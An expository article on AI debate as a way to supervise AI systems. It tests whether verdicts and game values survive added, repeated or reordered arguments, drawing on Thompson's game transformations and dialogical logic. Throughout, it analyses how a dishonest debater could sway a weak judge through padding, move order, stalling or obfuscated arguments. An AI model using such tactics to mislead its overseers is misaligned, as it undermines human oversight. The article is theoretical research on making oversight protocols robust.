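# Robustness of AI debate protocols to added, repeated or reordered arguments

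## What a debate protocol is, and what it means for extra moves not to matter

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems answer a question and argue over their answers before a judge, usually a person, who knows less than they do. The judge picks a winner, and the developers train both systems to win. Proponents hope that, under good rules, telling the truth is the best way to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI.

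A judge who knows less than the debaters may be swayed by things that have little to do with truth. One debater can overwhelm the other with weak arguments, repeat the same point five times, or hold back its strongest point until the end. Designers therefore want rules under which adding, repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference to who wins. This could mean either that the judge should reach the same verdict on a padded debate as on a plain one, or that the debaters' chances of winning should stay the same when the rules let them pad.

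### The debate game of 2018

In the simplest version of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, using a rule such as picking the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

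Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, and the judge leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one debater no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

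Each new argument here rightly changes the leading answer, because it supplies something the judge had not considered. But Irving and colleagues write that if every statement still swings the judge at the end of a debate, the method is not working. They suggest testing for this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements.

The design already gives some protection against padding. A debate follows a single line of argument, so if Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she has conceded that Bali beat Alaska, and she should lose. A debater in the 2018 game also needs to refute only one of the opponent's arguments, however many there are. Competitive debating between people, by contrast, penalizes speakers who leave some of the opponent's points unanswered, which rewards making many points. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that human judges may find the 2018 rule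 unintuitive, and may go on believing an emotionally convincing point after the other debater has exposed a weaker one as misleading.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, explain why such a game would be useful. Developers steer AI systems partly through human feedback, which becomes unreliable once the work is too hard for people to assess. A second system of similar ability can look for flaws in the work, so the judge only has to assess the flaws it points out. For this to work, it must be "harder to lie than to refute a lie" (Irving and colleagues, 2018). Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question, although in theory, with ideal debaters, a judge of modest ability can settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet build a strong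 safety argument on debate.

In AI research, "debate" can also mean that several models discuss a question in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods, which have no judge for the debaters to persuade, from the kind of debate discussed here.

### Protocols, strategies and the judge's view

A debate protocol is the set of rules for who may say what and when, what the judge sees, and how the judge chooses the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a formal version, with a set of possible strategies for each debater and a verifier that sets the payoff based on all the messages. A strategy specifies a debater's next move after every possible sequence of earlier moves. A transcript is the full sequence of moves in one debate.

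A winning strategy is a plan that wins whatever the opponent does. Under the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a debater whose claim is correct has a winning strategy, which is to break the claim honestly into smaller claims. The prover-estimator protocol guarantees only that every dishonest strategy can be beaten by some reply, and which reply wins may depend in a complicated way on that strategy.

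Chance or hidden moves can leave both sides without a winning strategy. It is then useful to look at the value of the game, which is the probability that a given debater wins when both sides play optimally. This is a single number because every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own) of a two-player zero-sum game has the same expected payoff, a standard result that *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) relies on. If a debate is finite, the debaters alternate and see every earlier move, and the verdict involves no chance, the value is 1 or 0, and one of the two has a winning strategy.

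The judge may see only part of the transcript $t$, or a summary of it. We call what the judge sees the judge's view, written $o(t)$. Two transcripts with the same view must get the same verdict because the judge cannot tell them apart. Game theorists call this imperfect information. The debaters may be able to tell the transcripts apart even when the judge cannot, and much of what follows depends on that difference.

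A judge can be ill-informed because it has a limited view or because it doesn't know the facts, as when the debaters have read the documents and the judge has not. Ignorance of the facts alone need not make a verdict sensitive to padding, because a judge with perfect memory and sound reasoning can treat the transcript as a set of evidence and ignore repetition and order.

Limiting what the judge sees can even make the verdict more stable, because the judge cannot be influenced by what is left out. In many protocols, the debaters narrow their dispute to smaller and smaller claims and, as Buhl and colleagues describe, the judge decides only the last one.

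Extra moves are more likely to matter when the judge sees the whole debate but cannot take it all in. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three neighbouring statements at a time. They note that such a judge is still powerful in theory, but expect people to find the task unnatural and perhaps to make more mistakes. If a debater puts enough filler between an argument and its rebuttal, the judge can no longer consider the two together.

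### Two kinds of invariance and three tests

Verdict invariance is a property of the judge. Let $t$ be a finished transcript, and let $t'$ be the same transcript with padding added or with moves repeated or reordered. The verdict is invariant if the judge $J$ picks the same winner for both, so that $J(o(t)) = J(o(t'))$. The debate is not replayed, and the definition does not depend on the debaters' strategies.

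Strategic invariance is a property of the whole game. A protocol $G$ is invariant if changing its rules to allow extra moves, allow repeats or change the speaking order gives a protocol $G'$ with the same value, $v(G) = v(G')$. If the only outcomes are winning and losing, $G$ is invariant if the same debater still has a winning strategy in $G'$. The debaters know the new rules and adapt to them.

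The three tests are addition, repetition and reordering, and each applies to verdicts and to games. They have counterparts in logic, in rules about the premises of a proof. Under weakening, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when another is added. Under contraction, a conclusion that follows from two copies of a premise also follows from one. Exchange allows the premises to be reordered. Logicians call these structural rules because they apply whatever the premises are about.

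The addition test needs a restriction when it is applied to a judge. Every transcript is the empty transcript with moves added, so a judge whose verdict no addition could change would give every transcript the same verdict, decided before the debate began. A useful result therefore has to specify which additions leave the verdict unchanged, such as irrelevant ones or further arguments from the side that is already winning. Games need no such restriction. Both sides may use their extra turns to make substantive arguments, and the game's value may still not change, because each side has an answer to whatever the other adds.

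### Three judges

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a company's accounts are in order. Alice says they are, and Bob says they aren't. Bob is right, because the same sale is recorded in both the company's north ledger and its south ledger. Each ledger looks clean on its own, so the judge has to see both to notice the duplicate. Bob first shows the judge the north ledger, Alice then points out that an auditor signed the accounts, and Bob then shows the south ledger.

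A counting judge rules for whoever made more arguments. A set judge lists the distinct arguments, ignoring who made them, how often and when. It rules for Bob if both ledgers are on the list and for Alice otherwise. A last-word judge rules for whoever spoke last. All three rule for Bob on this transcript.

If Alice mentions the auditor twice more at the end, the counting judge has three arguments for Alice against two for Bob and switches its verdict to Alice. The last-word judge also switches, but only because the copies came at the end. If they had come directly after the original remark, Bob would still have had the last word. The set judge's list is the same as before, so its verdict doesn't change. Moving Alice's one remark to the end of the original transcript, without repeating it, changes only the last-word judge's verdict.

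If Alice adds new but irrelevant statements, such as praise for the bookkeeper and a remark on the company's age, the counting judge rules for her, and so does the last-word judge if those statements come last. The set judge's verdict doesn't change. The set judge still fails the unrestricted addition test, because its verdict changed when Bob opened the south ledger, an addition that should matter. Before that, the list held only one ledger, and the judge would have ruled for Alice.

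| Judge | Addition | Repetition | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Set | Passes for irrelevant arguments only | Passes | Passes |
| Last-word | Fails if the new argument comes last | Fails if the copy comes last | Fails |

These results are about verdicts, and the values of the games behave differently. If both debaters have the same number of turns and an argument for each one, the debate always ends in a tie under the counting judge, so the tie-break sets the game's value however many rounds are added for both sides. Under the last-word judge, the second speaker wins a debate of any length. Extra rounds never change the value of either game, but both games are useless because who wins doesn't depend on the truth about the accounts.

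### When the judge cannot see the order but the debaters can

The set judge cannot see the order of the arguments, so it gives the same verdict on a given collection of arguments whatever their order. The outcome of the debate can still depend on which debater speaks last.

Suppose Alice and Bob each get one turn, in which they must open one of the two ledgers, even if it is already open. Bob wins if the judge sees both. If Alice goes first, Bob opens the other ledger and wins. If Bob goes first, Alice opens the same ledger again, so the judge sees a single clean ledger and she wins. The value of the game for Bob is therefore 1 when he goes second and 0 when he goes first. If they choose at the same time, each does best to pick at random, and Bob wins half the time.

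The reason is general. For any payoff $f(x,y)$ that one player wants high and the other low,

$$\max_x \min_y f(x,y) \le \min_y \max_x f(x,y).$$

A maximising player who chooses after seeing the other player's choice does at least as well as one who commits first. Kovařík and Carey use this inequality to prove that the second debater has an advantage in their model, where the judge's final belief depends only on which facts have been revealed.

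The same small game also fails the other two tests. If the rules forbid repeats, Bob wins in either order, because Alice can no longer use up her turn without revealing anything. If the rules allow repeats but give each side a second turn, Bob again wins in either order, because he can open whichever ledger is still closed. Further rounds don't change the result. Whether repeats are allowed therefore decides a one-turn debate, even though the judge cannot detect a repeat. Forbidding repeats is harder in ordinary language than with ledgers. Kovařík and Carey observe that a designer can block a repeated string automatically but has to rely on the judge to spot an old point in new words.

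Irving and colleagues saw the order effect in their own experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Both debaters saw the whole image. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they took turns revealing, three each. Its input recorded each pixel's position and brightness but not the order in which the pixels were revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, whereas the classifier alone, given six random pixels, was right on 59.4%. The honest debater won 90.4% of the time when moving second and 87.4% when moving first.

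The gap was much wider when the liar did not have to name a digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong. The honest debater then won 81.5% of the time moving second and 67.4% moving first. With two pixels each, those rates were 68.4% and 51.0%. A search program chose the moves, so these figures only approximate optimal play, but the honest debater did better moving second in every version.

The paper also gives an argument for why this should happen. A debater who can win by moving first can also win by moving second, by playing each turn as if the opponent's latest move had not yet happened. The same pixels are revealed in the end, so the judge cannot tell the difference. Strictly, the argument also needs a rule about repetition, because the opponent may have just revealed the pixel that the second player was about to reveal. The second player must then be free to repeat it or to waste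 the turn harmlessly.

To offset any advantage from move order, Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous statements, a pair of debates with the roles exchanged, or a points handicap like the one in Go. Kovařík and Carey choose the first speaker at random. All of these treat the debaters equally, but equal treatment does not ensure the right verdict. In the ledger game with one turn each, Bob, who is right, has only an even chance of winning if a coin toss decides who goes first. If each side gets a second turn, he is certain to win.

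### Who has asked this question

No published paper seems to apply all three tests together to debate protocols. The closest official question comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the *Economic Theory and Game Theory* part of its research agenda, the institute asks how an AI's best choice of what to reveal interacts with debate protocols, and under what assumptions the protocols fail. It also lists a narrower problem that resembles the addition test but concerns adding a rule rather than an argument. Prover-estimator debate dropped the counterarguments of the 2018 game, and the institute asks whether a protocol can restore them without also bringing back obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find.

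The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds work of this kind. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three grants. The closest to this topic, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, concerns the design of rules and information around AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Its description does not mention debate.

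Among papers, *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) comes closest. Its judge knows nothing about the case and announces in advance a rule that gives each side's chance of winning for every pair of arguments. The facts limit which arguments each side can make, and the side that deserves to win usually has more available. One such rule ranks all possible arguments at random and favours whichever side produces the higher-ranked one. The side with more arguments available is then more likely to win, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion as that advantage grows. The number of arguments a debater can choose from matters here, and should, but it is separate from the number the debater makes.

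In this model, each debater makes one move, at the same time as the other, so the moves have no order. Heckett and Conitzer point out that the model can also represent a debate with several rounds by treating each complete plan of play as a single action and tabulating the result of every pair of plans, though the table may be enormous. We can then compare two debates with different sequences of turns by comparing their tables.

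## Thompson's transformations: which rearrangements leave a game's value unchanged

Two debates are hard to compare by their tables when the tables are too large to write out. *Game of Thought* (2026), which applies game theory to language models that gather information, notes that the number of strategies can grow exponentially with the number of situations in which a player has to choose, even without duplicates. In 1952 the mathematician F. B. Thompson found a way to show that two games have the same table without writing it out. His RAND Corporation memorandum, *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, describes four small changes to a game's rules that leave the table unchanged, except that they may add or remove duplicate strategies. If a designer can turn one debate protocol into another using only these changes, the two have the same value.

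### From a tree to a table

Game theorists draw a game as a tree. Play starts at the root, a player moves at each branching point, and each end point lists the payoffs. Branching points that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player has to make the same choice at every point in the set.

The one-turn ledger debate, which Bob wins if the judge sees both ledgers, is a small example. It is a version of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Suppose Alice goes first and Bob cannot see which ledger she opened. His two branching points then form a single information set, so he has only two strategies. The table gives his chance of winning.

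| | Bob opens north | Bob opens south |
|---|---|---|
| Alice opens north | 0 | 1 |
| Alice opens south | 1 | 0 |

If Bob can see Alice's choice, his branching points are separate information sets. A strategy for Bob must then specify a reply to each ledger, so he has four strategies.

| | Always north | Always south | Same as Alice | The other ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice opens north | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
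| Alice opens south | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is a winning strategy for Bob, and the smaller table has nothing like it.

Duplicate strategies arise because a strategy must specify a choice even at points that it prevents play from reaching. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger give an example in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*. Player 1 stops or continues, then player 2 stops or continues, and then player 1 chooses again. Two of player 1's four strategies stop at once and differ only in the later choice, so they always lead to the same result. Merging them leaves three strategies. The table that remains after all such merging is the game's reduced normal form.

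### Four changes to the tree

*Interchange of moves* swaps two consecutive moves by different players when the second player doesn't know what the first did. In the ledger debate with hidden choices, putting Bob first gives the same two-by-two table. Two AI debaters' opening statements therefore count as simultaneous even if a computer runs the debaters one after the other, as long as neither sees the other's text.

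*Addition of a superfluous move* gives a player a choice that affects neither the payoffs nor what anyone else knows. Suppose Alice ticks one of two boxes on a form before opening a ledger, and neither Bob nor the judge ever sees the form. This gives her more strategies, but the added ones are duplicates, and merging them restores the original payoff table.

*Coalescing of moves* merges two consecutive choices by the same player into one when the player learns nothing between them. Its reverse splits one choice into two. For example, instead of deciding whether to concede and then which ledger to open, Alice could choose among all three options at the start (concede, open one ledger, or open the other). Similarly, a designer can split a long speech into several short statements if nobody else acts or learns anything between them and the judge treats them the same as the full speech.

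*Inflation-deflation* merges or separates information sets that differ only in a player's own earlier choices. For example, if Alice speaks twice, the rules may or may not let her see what she chose the first time. On Thompson's account this makes no difference, because a debater following a complete plan already knows what it chose.

Interchange covers part of the reordering test, while superfluous moves and coalescing cover part of the addition test. None of the four transformations is specifically about repetition. A repeated argument is a superfluous move only if the judge ignores it, the opponent learns nothing from it, and it doesn't take the place of a move that would have mattered. In the one-turn ledger debate, Alice's repeat does take the place of such a move, so banning it changes the table.

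### The theorem and the value of a debate

*Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni, 2019) states Thompson's result that two finite games have the same reduced normal form, up to relabelling, exactly when a finite number of these changes turns one into the other.

It is easy to check that each transformation preserves a game's reduced table, since it only renames strategies or adds or removes copies. Conversely, any two games with the same reduced table can be transformed into each other. Every tree can be reduced to a standard one, where each player picks a complete plan without seeing anyone else's, and games with the same reduced table lead to the same standard tree. Because the transformations are reversible, a designer can turn one game into the standard tree and then turn that tree into the other game.

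Thompson's list does not cover random moves, such as a coin toss that decides which debater speaks first. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, added two transformations for games with such moves.

To see why the value survives, let $A$ be the table of Bob's winning chances, and let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which Alice and Bob choose their rows and columns. The value for Bob is

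$$v=\max_y\min_x x^{\top}Ay=\min_x\max_y x^{\top}Ay.$$

This formula depends only on the table. The equilibria of a two-player zero-sum table are exactly the pairs of strategies that solve these two problems (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007). A duplicate column does not help Bob, because he could move all the probability he puts on the copy to the original. The same reasoning applies to duplicate rows, so all four changes preserve the value. They also preserve winning strategies, since a winning strategy for Bob is a column of ones.

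In the ledger debate with hidden choices, suppose Alice opens the north ledger with probability $p$. Bob wins with probability $p$ if he opens south and $1-p$ if he opens north. Alice does best to set $p=1/2$, and the value is 1/2 whoever goes first. With visible choices, the value is 1 or 0, depending on who goes first, so no sequence of Thompson's changes can convert between the hidden debate and either visible one.

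Two games with different tables can still have the same value. Suppose Alice may add a remark about the weather, which Bob hears and the judge ignores. Thompson would not count this as superfluous, because it gives Bob new strategies in which his choice depends on the remark. The value is still 1/2, because Alice can guarantee as much as before by always making the same remark, and Bob can do so by ignoring it. The same argument works for any zero-sum debate in which the extra remark does not affect the verdict or the later moves available, provided both debaters remember their own moves.

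### Debaters that forget

In *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games* (1994), Elmes and Reny argue that one of Thompson's transformations, inflation-deflation, changes a game's strategic features. It can turn a game with perfect recall, where players always remember what they knew and did, into one without it.

A debater's chances can halve if copies of it can't coordinate their random choices. Suppose two copies of a model argue for Alice, one before Bob's turn and one after, and nobody sees anyone else's choice. Each of the three opens one of two ledgers, and Alice's side wins if they all open the same one. If the copies can agree in advance on a ledger chosen at random, they match Bob half the time. If each copy has to randomise on its own, they can guarantee only a 1/4 chance of winning, because both must independently match Bob's choice. Showing the second copy the first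 copy's choice would restore the chance to 1/2, because the second could then open the same ledger.

Under inflation-deflation, the versions with and without the reminder are equivalent, because both tables list joint plans for the two copies. The value calculated from either table is 1/2, but copies with no shared plan or source of randomness cannot reach it unless the second sees the first's choice. This problem does not arise with perfect recall, because randomising move by move is then as good as randomising over complete plans (Kuhn's theorem, cited in *Game of Thought*).

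Elmes and Reny drop inflation-deflation and keep interchange, coalescing and a modified version of the superfluous move. These three transformations are enough to turn any finite game with perfect recall into its reduced normal form. *The strategic equivalence of extensive form games revisited* (Kasberger, 2013) gives the corresponding result in a different formal framework.

Battigalli and colleagues welcome the revision because they regard memory as a trait of the player, like preferences, rather than part of the rules. That view fits AI debaters less well, because developers decide how much of the transcript a model receives at each turn. If developers withhold some of the model's own earlier statements, they cannot rely on the revised theorem. In *Simplifying Imperfect Recall Games*, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) replace some games of this kind with equivalent ones that have a simpler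 information structure, though the new game may be exponentially larger.

### Why finer predictions can change

Many games have several Nash equilibria, some of which rest on threats that nobody would carry out. Game theorists rule out such equilibria with stricter solution concepts. One is subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every self-contained part of the game tree that starts from a single branching point. Thompson's transformations can change which equilibria are subgame perfect.

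Suppose Alice can settle a dispute with Bob or take it to a hearing, where she presents either weak or strong evidence. Bob has to concede or contest before seeing the evidence. This game is not zero-sum, and the table lists Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob concedes | Bob contests |
|---|---|---|
| Alice settles | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Alice presents weak evidence | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Alice presents strong evidence | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

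If Alice picks from all three options at once, the tree has no subgame apart from the whole game, and in one subgame-perfect equilibrium she settles because Bob would contest. If she instead decides first whether to settle and then which evidence to present, the hearing becomes a subgame in which strong evidence is better for her whatever Bob does. Bob therefore concedes, Alice expects 4 from a hearing, and the settlement equilibrium is no longer subgame-perfect. Splitting the choice is the reverse of coalescing and leaves the reduced normal form unchanged.

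Kohlberg and Mertens take this as a defect of the solution concept. If the transformations preserve everything strategically relevant, a prediction should not depend on which tree represents the game. They therefore list invariance, along with backwards induction and iterated dominance, among the conditions that a strategically stable equilibrium should meet. They found that no rule picking single equilibria could satisfy all their conditions, so they proposed predicting sets of equilibria.

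Battigalli and colleagues use a narrower equivalence, based on the paths of play that strategies produce. They prove that interchange and coalescing are enough to turn any game into any other that is equivalent in this sense. Under some accounts of rational play, though not subgame perfection, equivalent games have the same solution, while games that only share a payoff table can have different solutions.

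Even interchange may not always preserve a game's value because, as Battigalli and colleagues point out, only the first mover can fear being spied on. In the ledger debate with hidden choices, suppose the second speaker secretly sees the first speaker's choice with probability $q$. The second speaker wins for certain after a peek and half the time otherwise, so their overall chance of winning is $q+(1-q)/2=(1+q)/2$. With a 10% chance of a leak, Bob wins 55% of the time going second and 45% going first.

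Another difficulty, which Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger raise, is that the reduced table may not contain enough information to rebuild the tree. In their three-decision game, the reduced table has three strategies for player 1, two for player 2, and four distinct outcomes. A tree with exactly that table would give each player a single decision. If player 1 moved first, two of the three options would have to end the game immediately, but only one row of the table has a fixed outcome. If player 2 moved first, one column would need a fixed outcome, but neither has one. Recovering the order of play therefore requires a record of which duplicates were merged.

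None of this changes the value of a zero-sum debate, because every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium and so gives the same value. Stricter concepts matter for what a debater should do after someone makes a mistake. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger describe a remedy based on proper equilibrium, a refinement in which players are much less likely to make worse mistakes. A proper equilibrium of the table leads to sensible play in every tree with that table. Miltersen and Sørensen can compute one for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the game, but the full tree of a debate in ordinary language would be far too large.

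### How people and models play equivalent games

The theorem assumes that players notice when two games are equivalent, but in experiments people sometimes play equivalent games differently. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, studied games in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop and take the larger share of a pot. Participants either moved in turn, stated at the start when they would stop, or filled in a complete plan. They stopped later when they only named a stopping point, although the reduced normal form was the same under all three methods. In five of the six games, results did not differ significantly between moving in turn and filling in a complete plan.

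Hu and colleagues explain this with a model in which the least sophisticated players choose at random and others respond to them. Duplicates matter in this model because a debater choosing at random among the north ledger, the south ledger and a second copy of the south option opens the south ledger two-thirds of the time. Hu and colleagues also cite a survey of 29 comparisons between choosing in turn and stating strategies in advance, of which 16 found no difference, four found differences and nine had mixed results.

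The order of moves can affect how people play even when they can't see each other's moves. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, tested this with the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two people claim compensation and the lower claimant earns a bonus at the other's expense. First movers chose the equilibrium claim 37% of the time, compared with 15% for second movers. In a trust game, order had no significant effect.

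Capra and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Camerer and Karjalainen on matching pennies with hidden moves. The player who wanted the coins to differ, as Bob wants the ledgers to differ, preferred to pick a side when moving first and to let a random device choose when moving second.

Language models may also be sensitive to how a game is presented. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025), AI agents repeatedly chose routes through a congested network. Their play was less stable and further from equilibrium when their record of past rounds listed raw payoffs instead of regrets (how much better another choice would have done). The two records contain different information, so this is not a clean test of Thompson's transformations.

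### When an argument changes what people know

Ordinary arguments rarely meet Thompson's conditions. If Alice mentions that an auditor signed the accounts, Bob can ask who paid the auditor, but not if she mentions it after his last turn. Delaying the remark that long is not an interchange of moves, because it leaves Bob with less information when he chooses what to say.

Adding or reordering arguments can also change the payoffs. If the listener has room for only a few arguments, as in economists' models of simultaneous and sequential debate, an extra one uses up some of that room. Even hidden moves are not always interchangeable. If Alice and Bob open their ledgers without seeing each other's choice, swapping the order of their moves still reverses the last-word judge's verdict, because it changes the payoffs at the end of the tree.

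The theorem takes the judge's verdicts as given, so a designer has to establish separately that the judge ignores order or filler. In a protocol with sealed opening statements followed by open rebuttals, interchange guarantees that the debaters can submit the openings in either order without changing the game's value, provided the judge ignores that order. It does not guarantee this for the rebuttals.

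## Logical dialogue games: when repeating a move decides who wins

Logicians have studied debate games that need no judge, because the rules alone determine the winner. Paul Lorenzen introduced these games in the 1950s, and he and Kuno Lorenz developed them into a field called dialogical logic. One player, Proponent, puts forward a logical formula, and the other, Opponent, disputes it. Since the rules are exact, logicians can change only the rule on repetition and work out who then wins. For example, in the game for classical logic, Proponent can defend some formulas only if he may answer the same challenge twice.

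### Challenges and defences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) gives the following standard rules. Proponent begins by stating the thesis, which is the formula in dispute. Every later move either challenges something the other player has stated or defends against a challenge. The form of a statement determines how players challenge and defend it.

| Statement | Challenge | Defence |
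|---|---|---|
| A and B | Ask for A, or ask for B | State the half requested |
| A or B | Ask for one of the two | State A or state B |
| If A, then B | State A | State B |
| Not A | State A | None |

The challenger chooses which half of an "and" statement to test, while the defender chooses which half of an "or" statement to defend. Statements about all or some objects work the same way. If a player states that every invoice is genuine, the challenger picks the invoice to test, but if the player states only that at least one is genuine, the defender picks the invoice.

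An atomic statement, such as "the north ledger is clean", has no logical parts, and neither player may challenge it. Opponent may state one whenever the table allows, but Proponent may state one only if Opponent has already stated it. A player with no legal move on their turn loses.

Suppose the thesis is "if both ledgers are clean, the north ledger is clean". Opponent challenges it by stating that both ledgers are clean. Proponent cannot yet reply that the north ledger is clean, because Opponent has not stated this on its own. He therefore challenges her "and" statement by asking for its first half. She has to state that the north ledger is clean, and he copies her statement to defend the thesis. She has no move left, so he wins.

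Whoever moves last wins, as with the last-word judge. But here the content of the thesis matters, because Proponent can run out of atomic statements to copy.

A single win for Proponent proves little, since Opponent may have played badly. For example, if the thesis is "$p$, and if $p$ then $p$", where $p$ is atomic, Proponent wins if Opponent asks for the second half, but loses at once if she asks for the first, because he cannot state $p$. Logicians therefore call a formula valid in the game only if Proponent has a winning strategy for it.

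### Answering the same challenge twice

Now let the thesis be "$p$ or not $p$", the law of excluded middle. Opponent asks Proponent for one of the two halves. Proponent cannot state $p$, because Opponent has not stated it yet, so he states "not $p$". Opponent challenges this by stating $p$. The table gives no defence for a negation, and Proponent cannot challenge an atomic statement. If he may not go back to an earlier challenge, he has no move and loses.

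But Opponent has just stated $p$, so Proponent could now copy it. If the rules let him answer her first challenge again, he states $p$, she has no reply, and he wins.

The first outcome is correct for intuitionistic logic, which accepts "A or B" only when there is a proof of A or a proof of B. The second is correct for classical logic, which treats every statement as either true or false. *Toward a structure theory for Lorenzen dialogue games* (Alama, 2013) presents both plays and the general theorems behind them, which Walter Felscher proved in 1985. Proponent has a winning strategy for exactly the intuitionistically valid formulas under the stricter rules, and under the relaxed rules for exactly the classical tautologies, the formulas that are true whatever the facts.

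These sets of rules differ in two restrictions. Under the intuitionistic rules, players may answer a challenge only once, and they must answer the most recent unanswered challenge first. Proponent's second answer breaks both restrictions because it answers the same challenge again and skips the challenge to "not $p$", which he can never answer. Either restriction alone would block this move, so he needs to be free to reorder his answers as well as repeat them. Alama leaves open which logic results from lifting only the restriction on order.

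In debate-protocol terms, the game fails the repetition test for strategic invariance, because allowing a second answer gives the winning strategy to Proponent instead of Opponent. The second answer corresponds to contraction in a proof. One standard classical proof of excluded middle derives the formula twice, once from $p$ and once from "not $p$", and then uses contraction to merge the two copies.

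Proponent's winning play would look odd in an ordinary debate, since he first states "not $p$" and then $p$. In the AI debate game of 2018, switching from Alaska to Hawaii counts as a concession, which is closer to the intuitionistic rule. In the classical game, both statements defend the same thesis, and Opponent herself supplied the evidence for the second one.

### How many repetitions are enough

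If players can repeat moves without limit, a play may never end. Dialogical logicians prevent this with repetition ranks. After Proponent states the thesis, Opponent chooses a positive whole number as her rank, and then Proponent chooses his. In the classical game, a player's rank is the number of times that player may challenge the same statement or answer the same challenge. In the intuitionistic game, it limits only challenges, because players can answer each challenge only once. With a rank of 2, Proponent can therefore win when the thesis is excluded middle under the classical rules, but not under the intuitionistic ones.

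A rank of 1 is enough for Opponent. Clerbout (2011), in *The gap in the proof*, stated that Proponent has a winning strategy in the full game exactly when he has one in the version where Opponent chooses rank 1. The result covers both propositional logic, which has only the connectives in the table, and first-order logic, which adds statements about all or some objects. One direction is immediate, because a strategy that beats every choice of rank also beats rank 1. For the other direction, Clerbout had to show that if Opponent cannot win at rank 1, she cannot win at any rank.

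The idea is that a player who can answer a challenge once can answer it again. If Opponent first asks for one half of an "and" statement and later for the other, Proponent's strategy already had to cover the second request. Proponent also chooses his rank after Opponent chooses hers, so he can allow himself enough moves to respond.

The proof still had a gap when Clerbout announced the talk. His later thesis on these games, *Etude sur quelques sémantiques dialogiques* (Clerbout, 2013), matches winning strategies in the classical game with proofs by tableaux, a standard method that breaks formulas down in a tree. Clerbout describes his proof of this match as the first complete and correct one for dialogue games in which every play is finite, since Felscher's earlier proof allowed infinite plays.

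Excluded middle shows that Proponent needs a rank of at least 2, and in first-order logic no fixed rank is enough. Suppose Opponent has stated that every invoice is genuine, and also that if invoice 1 is genuine, then if invoice 2 is genuine, invoice 3 is not. Proponent can win, but he first needs her to state separately that each of the three invoices is genuine. To do this he must challenge her "every" statement three times, which requires a rank of 3. The same example with a hundred invoices requires a rank of 100.

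No computer program can calculate a sufficient rank for every first-order formula. Once both ranks are fixed, a program can check all the plays that matter, treating unused names as interchangeable. If it could also calculate a large enough rank for Proponent, it could decide whether each first-order formula is valid, which logicians have proved impossible. For propositional games, there is a method that always decides validity, and Clerbout attributes this to a property of the ranks.

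The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that a player cannot generally win just by choosing a large rank. A large rank does not help a player who has no good answer to give. But a limit on repetition can hurt only Proponent, because he sometimes needs to repeat a move and Opponent never does. If each player could make each challenge and each answer only once, Proponent could lose a game he should win, even though the rule treats both players equally.

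### Removing one rule from the classical game

Felscher's games limit repetition without using ranks. Opponent may attack each of Proponent's statements at most once, and an optional rule requires her to respond only to his immediately preceding move. Adding the optional rule to the intuitionistic game doesn't change which formulas Proponent can win. Alama and Uckelman (2010), in *A curious dialogical logic and its composition problem*, worked out what happens when the classical game is played without this rule, where one might also expect it to make no difference.

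They found that Opponent can stall. In the example of the two ledgers, Proponent asks for the first half of Opponent's "and" statement, she states that the north ledger is clean, and he copies her. Previously the play ended there. Without the optional rule, she can answer his earlier request again, because the remaining rules limit only how often she attacks. He then has to move and can only repeat something, after which she repeats her answer. Neither player ever runs out of moves, and Proponent wins only if the play ends, so he no longer has a winning strategy even though the thesis is obviously valid.

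Alama and Uckelman prove a general version of this. Once Opponent has defended any statement, Proponent cannot win that play, so a winning strategy must never give her anything to defend. They call the set of formulas he can still win N. It contains "$p$ or not $p$", where Opponent only challenges. But if "$p$ and $p$" replaces $p$ throughout, giving

$$(p \land p) \lor \neg(p \land p),$$

Proponent can no longer win, because to get $p$ from Opponent he has to challenge her "and" statement, and her answer lets her stall. Stating $p$ twice changes who can win even though it adds no information.

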